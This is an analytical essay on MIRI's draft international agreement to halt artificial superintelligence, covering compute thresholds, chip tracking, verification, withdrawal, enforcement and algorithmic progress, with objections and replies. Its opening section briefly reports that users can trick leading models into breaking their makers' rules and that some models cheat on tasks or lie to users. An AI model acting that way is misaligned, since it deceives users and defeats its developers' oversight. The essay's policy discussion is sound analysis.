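# Objections to MIRI's draft agreement to halt artificial superintelligence, and MIRI's replies

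## What would the draft agreement require?

The draft agreement is an example text for an international accord to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the accord, other countries would join, and the halt could last for decades. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote the text at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and published it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles in treaty language, with commentary and precedents, many from nuclear and chemical arms control.

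Scher and colleagues argue for a halt partly because of how companies build AI. Engineers use an automated training process to set the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a language model's behaviour. Nobody can yet inspect those numbers and say with confidence what the model will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues take it as a warning that users can still trick leading models into breaking their makers' rules, and that some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They expect that someone will build ASI before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making such systems reliably pursue human aims. Their starting point is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that ASI built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. MIRI's *Summary*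 of the agreement also gives catastrophe as the most likely outcome.

Someone much less pessimistic could still accept the proposal. MIRI says many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least that chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. MIRI calls a 10% risk unacceptable, since governments demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents and other dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is reasonable, but a precaution must also work without imposing too great a burden, and most objections to the draft concern one of those two requirements.

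The authors want an international deal because they think restraint by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

### Counting computation and tracking chips

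The draft limits the amount of computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Ideally a ban would apply to what an AI can do, but MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, which might be too late. Developers can estimate the FLOP for a training run before they start it, and more computation generally yields a more capable model, though better data and algorithms can also improve a model without more computation.

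A second unit, the H100-equivalent, measures how fast hardware can do this arithmetic. It equals the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a chip for AI data centres that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Most consumer PC hardware has between a third and a tenth of that capacity, according to MIRI. Dividing the FLOP in a training run by the combined speed of the chips gives the time the run takes. Sixteen H100s, working at the lower 8-bit precision and at half their theoretical speed, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

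Chips matter to the plan because they are much easier to track than software, which anyone can copy and send abroad in minutes. AI chips are expensive physical objects, frontier training takes thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Those plants depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues concede that China's emerging domestic supply chain is an important exception, but still judge that monitoring production is quite feasible.

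### The limits

The draft prohibits training above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Between that and the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training that adapts or improves a model after its first large run. The draft counts any new training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. The rationale is that people already have copies of many powerful models and will keep using them, but governments can still stop anyone from making large changes to them.

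| Size of the run | Training a new model | Further training of an older model | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free | Up to about 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval | 7 to 73 days |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Prohibited | 73 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

These limits are low. MIRI estimates that a training run at the Strict Threshold would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the threshold allows, and about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The draft would require new models to use less computation than systems that were already behind the frontier when it was written.

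Governments could enforce the thresholds only if they knew where the chips were. Article V therefore requires every covered chip cluster, meaning a set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university laboratories but very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their hardware to a monitored site and use it remotely. Members would update their register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

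The deadlines are not quite consistent. Article V allows 120 days to find, list and gather every covered cluster, but the timetable in the paper's appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. That timetable puts the largest sites under monitoring on the first day and clusters above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100.

Article VI covers new chips. Monitors would track each one from the factory to its installation in a declared facility, and any plant where they couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to states outside the agreement would be denied by default.

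Article VII adds chip use verification, because a chip's location does not show what it is being used for. Inspectors and cameras would be on site, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. Officials could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. Another method is to connect chips with slow network cables. With 2025 methods, training a model requires far more data to pass between chips than running a finished one (inference), so slow cables would permit inference but make large-scale training impractical. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

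Articles VIII and IX turn to research, because better algorithms could let developers do more with the same computation. Restricted research includes:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites outside monitored facilities
- better AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them

Officials would classify each restricted topic as prohibited or controlled, meaning that work may continue under monitoring. Each member would need a domestic agency with the power to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

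The agreement would leave much AI use and research legal. People could keep using existing models, including those far above the Strict Threshold, and could look for better ways to prompt them. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling could continue if it did not advance general capabilities. Officials could also grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even for training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

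### Who would decide

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. It would act only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would coordinate inspections, collect declarations and propose changes to the thresholds. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

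This gives the two powers a great deal of control, including over scrutiny of themselves. A challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) also needs consensus, so as the draft is worded, either country could block an inspection on its own soil. Both would still do their own verification through their intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to give them everything it learned. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. The articles also cover withdrawal and, as a last resort, the use of force against a project that is trying to build ASI.

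### One training run, from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to train a new language model with 10^23 FLOP, which is ten times the Monitored Threshold and a tenth of the Strict Threshold. The run would take about 12 days on 100 H100s. That many H100s make a covered chip cluster, so they would already be in a monitored facility.

Before training starts, the company's government reports the run to the Technical Body, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of total FLOP. The Body's staff examine the data under supervision, with safeguards against copying. They can also approve in advance small changes that the company may make during training.

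Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the facility. They check that the code uses only techniques on the Technical Body's approved list, so a company could not use a promising new algorithm in the run. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or ask for changes, and Article IV sets no deadline for their decision.

Once training begins, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. It could also test the finished model, partly to learn whether the thresholds were still low enough. Other countries would not get access to the model without its owner's consent, but the United States and China would both receive information about the run. A company worried about trade secrets might well find that the hardest condition to accept.

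The agreement would have prohibited the company from using twice as much computation to improve a model from before the agreement, because that run would exceed the limit on post-training.

### Earlier and later versions

The same run would face different rules under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft has the same numerical thresholds but puts a new central agency in charge of verification. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, and did not ask for more time, the company could go ahead. The agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Its Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would approve inspections by majority vote.

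The November 2025 draft leaves most verification to states, especially the United States and China. It adds the list of approved techniques and narrows the research restrictions, which in the earlier text covered all research into AI other than machine learning. It also adds a path to staged adoption, whereas the earlier text advised against taking smaller steps first. In July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the main paper, with the same title and thresholds, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. The agreement's articles remain in the appendices of the 2025 version.

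Scher and colleagues write that the thresholds "constitute our best guess, but they should still be treated only as guesses", and that negotiators would need to study and revise many of them. They acknowledge that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and opens "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think fewer than the current course does. Verification might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient to prevent ASI if governments put it into effect immediately, but they do not expect that to happen: "There is not yet political will to implement this agreement."

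## Would the United States and China join, and would the agreement hold?

### Neither government wants a halt

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe that ASI could kill everyone, themselves included. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that any government that understood the danger would want to join a ban and help enforce it, because its own people would die if the ban failed.

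Whether the agreement would hold depends largely on how likely leaders think it is that ASI would kill everyone. MIRI argues that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. But the book's website accepts that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and 10% is not far from 5%. If a leader weighs the two outcomes by their probabilities, and p is the chance of extinction, winning a race alone looks better than a halt when the gain from winning is more than p/(1 − p) times the loss from extinction. That fraction is 1/19 at a 5% risk, 1/9 at 10%, and 1 at 50%. A leader who put the risk at 10% could prefer a halt to an open race, which the other side might win, and still be tempted to race in secret. Inspections and the threat of punishment would reduce the temptation. The agreement would still be much safer if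 leaders thought ASI was almost certain to kill them, but MIRI would find it harder to persuade them of that.

In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, a May 2026 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, admitted that he doesn't know how to get from today's politics to a consensus among world leaders. He takes hope from Ronald Reagan, who was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Bourgon thinks the film helped persuade Reagan to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. He adds that Donald Trump likes making deals and can change his positions. The comparison with Reagan is imperfect because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and nobody in either government doubted what they could do, while experts still disagree about whether ASI would be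 catastrophic. A disaster that settled the question might leave no one to act on it. In August 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft, published a framework for predicting whether "warning shots" would lead society to respond effectively.

In the meantime, Scher and colleagues outline a series of stages. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before very large training runs. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and the full agreement would follow in the fourth. Bourgon suggests an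 even smaller first step, in which both countries stop their companies from openly releasing models with dangerous skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Each side could easily check whether the other was complying.

This makes the early steps plausible, since ordinary fear of hackers and accidents could motivate most of them. The two countries had already agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. But at the third stage, governments would have to discuss giving up something they value, and the proposal doesn't explain what would lead them to do that. It describes what leaders could do if they became frightened, without showing that they will. A ready text could still be useful in that event, particularly if MIRI is right that every year of delay makes chips and research harder to control.

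### What the two governments did in 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) explains that this is Trump's name for AI in general. China's statement used the term "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The incident channel resembles part of MIRI's second stage. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged the two countries to use the meeting to gain time for AI control to catch up, but neither government's announcement of the dialogue mentioned any limit on training.

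American policy then moved further from MIRI's proposal. Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November, Euronews reported that he had rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The administration's own measure was an accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Such an accord governs how companies manage their work but leaves them free to train models of any size.

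The United States has also been organising other countries around the AI supply chain, as MIRI recommends, but it is treating China as a danger rather than a partner. In November it agreed with eight other governments to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

China's record is somewhat more encouraging. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, says that over four years China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Chinese officials therefore have experience that an inspection system would need. But the Carnegie Endowment also says that the rules did not dramatically slow innovation, so we can't infer from them whether Beijing would accept rules designed to stop it. China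 also risks fairly little by calling for cooperation, because it is in second place and a limit on the most advanced systems would affect the leader first. Still, the events of 2026 suggest that the more immediate obstacle is in Washington, although critics of a treaty often assume that China would be the one to refuse. That fits the argument in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that simple inspections could already make unapproved training very hard to hide.

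### The American lead and China's word

Even a frightened American president might refuse to give up the country's lead. China could use the halt to catch up, or sign and then cheat.

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead, but the draft would make it hard for China to catch up legally. The training limits and the controls on chip production and chip research would apply in both countries. American companies could keep running the models they had when the agreement began, and no Chinese company could lawfully train a larger one to match them. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead and turn it into a lasting economic or military advantage. That is a large sacrifice for anyone who thinks an American company could control ASI. MIRI thinks nobody could control it, so in its view the United States would not be giving up a real advantage.

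The case for a deal depends partly on how far the United States is ahead of China. *America First* (2026), a Substack post, contends that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down by itself. Scher and colleagues put the gap at about six months. If the lead is long, Washington could slow down for a while without a deal, but it would also give up more by signing one. A short lead would make a unilateral pause nearly useless, and Washington would give up less by agreeing to a joint halt.

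Sceptics who expect cheating can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff until the early 1990s. That convention had no inspection system, whereas MIRI's draft relies on inspectors and intelligence services. Whether they would find hidden chips or secret research is a separate technical question.

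However, finding a violation might not save the agreement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, provided for on-site inspections and was meant to last indefinitely. The United States accused Russia of breaking it, failed to bring Russia back into compliance, and left in 2019. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

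Beijing might also struggle to make its own officials comply. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials who see an AI company as a source of growth could have similar reasons to protect it. The civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent, since China already lets international inspectors work there alongside its national regulators. In the longer term, China's growing ability to make its own chips is probably a bigger worry, because China would lose less by breaking the agreement if it depended less on foreign suppliers.

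### Leaving the agreement

Article XV lets a country withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, which is standard treaty language, but the conditions it sets are much less common. The country must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must help the other members confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other members could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build ASI.

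Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. One reader of the draft asked online why any superpower would give up power it could never take back, and recalled that the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan to put nuclear weapons under United Nations control after the Second World War. Someone from MIRI's side replied that negotiators would argue at length over this part, that the team had no particular expertise in it, and that they personally had little confidence in the specific terms. They also argued that leaving would be unattractive anyway, because members would have access to AI chips for running existing models, while a country outside would get no chips or would risk having its AI projects disrupted.

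That answer is reasonable for most countries, which import their chips, but much weaker for the United States and China. American companies design most AI chips, China is building its own supply chain, and both countries have nuclear weapons. If either left and kept its data centres, the other would have to choose between accepting this, resuming its own AI development and risking a war. Article XV also doesn't specify whether a departing superpower would keep its veto on the Executive Council, which must approve where the surrendered hardware goes.

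Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips, or design new chips to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if a member left. Any of these measures would make a sudden exit harder, but each superpower would have to let a rival disable equipment its economy increasingly depends on. The measures might therefore make the agreement last longer but also make the two countries less likely to sign it.

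Some people who want a US-China deal have used war games to test how long one might last. An advocate of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a controlled slowdown, reported that his group had run a number of these games and that the agreement often broke down. He strongly favoured measures that would make it harder to leave. He gave no figures and did not describe how the games were run or why the agreements failed, so we can't estimate from his report how likely a real one would be to collapse. But the report comes from people who want international control of AI to work, and a halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of government in Washington and at least one change of leader in Beijing.

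### Countries and groups outside it

Even if both superpowers joined and stayed, someone else might build ASI. In a November 2025 post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a single reckless project could make everyone else's restraint pointless. The team also warns that researchers might move to countries without restrictions, and that member countries might secretly send their forbidden research there. Companies outside the agreement could undercut members' companies that had to pay for monitoring, and those companies would then lobby their own governments to leave.

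The team first replies that countries would have incentives to join. Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and, more importantly, would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Since chips wear out and become obsolete, their existing stock would lose value over time. Members would also prohibit their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work, to make them more expensive for foreign programmes to hire.

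Denying chips to those outside the agreement looks like the strongest part of MIRI's reply. A criminal group would find it hard to assemble thousands of specialised chips and run them for months without a government's protection, and most governments could not replace the suppliers they had lost. This approach depends on training continuing to need so much hardware. MIRI concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but thinks a country with few chips would need many years to do this.

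Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) under its present status, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would be more sensitive, because it would cover the island's most valuable industry and Beijing would help run the body in charge.

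MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue forbidden weapons. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, later withdrew, and tested a bomb in 2006 despite severe sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired nuclear weapons, without joining the treaty. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a fairly good result by the standards of most arms control, but a similar record would be disastrous for this agreement, given that Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one unauthorised ASI to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

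The record does support the more modest claim that a treaty can delay a country's weapons program. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon twenty-one years after joining the treaty, and MIRI's draft is meant to gain time. The book's website suggests that eighty years without ASI might be enough. North Korea could also mine its own uranium, whereas it has no prospect of making advanced AI chips. But a country trying to build ASI would probably need to stay near the front of a fast-moving field, which North Korea did not need to do, so the two delays may not be comparable.

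### Force and the risk of war

Iran shows what the last steps of enforcement might look like. The United Nations imposed sanctions, and in 2010 the United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to wreck many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Most of the sanctions ended after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and American aircraft did the same nine days later. MIRI treats these strikes as a precedent for limited force. They did not end the conflict, and by September 2026 CBS News had an "Iran War" section on its website. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

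Yudkowsky takes up the harder case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written that spring after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He mostly argues that private violence cannot stop AI, because other people and companies would carry on, and that only a law applied everywhere could, backed by force that everyone could predict and therefore avoid. He imagines that North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says the United States and China should warn it to shut the site down, and destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refuses. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but thinks the great powers should accept that risk. He wants them to state the threat plainly in advance, since wars have begun when a government misread how others would respond.

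A critic replied online that he agreed with Yudkowsky that private violence could not prevent extinction, but that international law could not either, because powerful states ignore their commitments when it suits them. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded anyway, and no outside power sent its army to stop it. The critic also argued that nuclear deterrence worked because both sides expected to lose a war, whereas many governments think the first country to build ASI would win. Defenders of a treaty answered that Ukraine had received a great deal of military aid, and that no other government believed its own survival was at stake there. Both sides therefore agree that enforcement would depend on what leaders believe, but the critic thinks leaders will not become afraid enough in time.

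*The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals, and says the usual analogy with non-proliferation has shortcomings. An alliance is a better model for countries that would have to act quickly and accept risks together. But rivals usually form an alliance after they have recognised a common enemy, which the United States and China have not done.

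The draft's wording adds to the danger of war. Article XII describes force as a last resort and requires it to be necessary and proportionate. But a member could use it against another member or an outsider on its own judgement of "credible evidence", without the Council's prior approval. Article II also requires members to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build ASI. A training run costing little more than a million dollars could meet that definition. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country that had never signed.

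## Could hidden chips or better algorithms defeat the limits?

The threat of force can only deter cheating that somebody would notice. The draft therefore relies on monitors finding nearly all the world's AI chips, and on nobody being able to build dangerous models with the chips the monitors miss. Better algorithms make the second condition harder to meet because they let developers do more with less hardware.

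### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors can count new chips at the few factories that make them, but existing chips are spread among companies, universities and government agencies. Scher and colleagues want each government to find the clusters on its own territory, while other members check that it has not missed or hidden any.

Owners would have to report their clusters. To find hidden chips, officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers such as NVIDIA and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. They could also interview people who build data centres, pay owners to give up their chips, and run sting operations against smugglers. Foreign governments would depend more on satellites, electricity data and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum in other member countries. A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large building, an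 electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre.

Smaller clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to break the limits:

| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
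|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

Most AI chips are in a few very large sites, so officials could probably register the majority within days. Sites with around 1,000 chips are a bigger worry because they could pass the Strict Threshold in less than two weeks, and satellites would be of limited help in finding them.

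### What the missing chips could do

In a November 2025 post for the MIRI Technical Governance Team, Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though he says nobody knows. The high figure is plausible because Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Suppose someone used the missing chips for a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times the Strict Threshold. At 990 trillion operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would perform 9.9×10^18 operations a second and finish the run in about 585 days. With 500,000 chips, it would take about 12 days.

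This assumes that one project controls all the missing chips, can network them and can keep them fully busy. The chips would probably belong to many owners in different countries. Half a million H100s in one place would also draw at least 350 megawatts, as much as a small city, and would be very hard to hide. The 12-day figure is therefore close to a worst case. But even under the low estimate, 585 days is short compared with a halt that might last decades.

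Scher replies that the stock of hidden chips should shrink because monitors would keep finding some, others would wear out, and tracking at the factories would make them hard to replace. He also expects leaders who fear extinction to punish cheating severely, and to spend billions of dollars on better verification if the first methods are inadequate.

This is a good answer for the later years of a halt and for any project large enough to be noticed, but it is weaker for the first few years. Scher knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips fail, and Scher and colleagues put a chip's typical life cycle at a few years, which is long enough for the 585-day run. Punishment also deters only people who expect to be caught, so it can't fully make up for weak detection.

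Monitors would also find it harder to judge the threat over time, because they wouldn't know what a secret project might have achieved. One suggestion is to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a cheater might have. Scher is undecided, because such a project might resemble the test attacks that companies commission on their own computer systems, or it might lead governments to build something dangerous while chasing a rival that didn't exist.

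MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in the draft agreement's original definition of a covered chip cluster. The definition set its size limit by computing speed alone, so some prohibited training was possible on hardware that nobody had to register. MIRI has now added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware.

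MIRI says the change closes the loophole. But a determined government could probably afford to pay twice as much, so the change helps more by making the operation larger and easier to detect. The episode also suggests that a real agreement would need frequent technical corrections, which the draft allows through the Director-General's emergency powers.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. The draft cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that this requirement fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023. The study covered only pre-training, the first large training run.

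Scher's more recent estimate is much higher. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure of capability, for models released between 2023 and 2025. At each capability level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, to see how quickly the requirement fell. The median across levels was 16× a year, and an average using his own weights gave about 60×. After considering other evidence, he expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2× and 200×.

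The rate matters a great deal to the draft. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the same chips could reach that capability in 730/r^n days after n years. The last column gives the time until a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22, and so could be trained without permission.

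| Fall per year | Time needed after 1 year | Time needed after 2 years | Until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 365 days | 183 days | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 243 days | 81 days | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 73 days | 7 days | 2 years |
| 20× | 37 days | 1.8 days | 1.5 years |

Better algorithms would also make hidden chips more dangerous. If algorithms improved 20× a year for two years, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could match the 585-day run in about a day and a half.

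Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised Scher's estimate online. He first argued that it depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections are harder to answer. The results for individual capability levels ranged from about 1.2× to more than 19,000× a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on tests. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Still, Shah agreed that 3× was too low. He predicted that the computation needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year,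 although he thought this would overstate true progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that published estimates of algorithmic progress, including their error ranges, run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models, and many developers don't disclose how much computation they used. The essay's author, who worked on some of the estimates, guesses 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. A cautious government could therefore reasonably plan for 20× a year, though that figure is an assumption and not a measurement.

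Six years of progress at 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI's author thinks better training data explains much of the difference. One technique, distillation, trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of the computation. The draft would leave today's large models in use, so they could still be used for distillation unless officials restricted it.

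MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is more favourable to MIRI. It attributes 91% of the efficiency gains to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, algorithmic progress has been much slower for small models, and a cap on computation would itself hold it back. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran experiments of up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times as large.

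### Why the draft bans research

If algorithms kept improving, monitors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of progress at once. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

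Limits on chips alone would not stop research into better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimates the computation behind the experiments in each original paper. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have produced about half of the innovations. About two thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s, and a similar share used less than 10^22 FLOP. The Transformer, one of the most important advances in the field, was also among those that needed the least computation. Its experiments took about 4×10^19 FLOP, or 1/250 of the Monitored Threshold, on hardware less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

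Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, concludes that "compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that an idea succeeds in large models, so chip limits might slow progress more than the figures suggest. The computation used to develop new innovations was also growing by about 2.5× a year. But researchers with fewer chips would learn to use them more carefully. The study makes a strong case that MIRI's plan needs a research ban, but it also shows that the ban would be hard to enforce, because much of the forbidden work could be done on unmonitored hardware.

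### Could anyone enforce the ban?

Officials would first have to decide what the ban covers. Scher admits that his team has no good, specific definition of restricted research and has not settled on a way to verify compliance. The draft relies on vague terms such as "significantly" and "dramatically", and it exempts work on particular applications. That exemption would often be hard to apply, because a more efficient way to train a model for drug discovery might also work for a chatbot, and its inventor might not know this in advance. The Technical Body would have to rule on such cases, including those that affect AI safety research.

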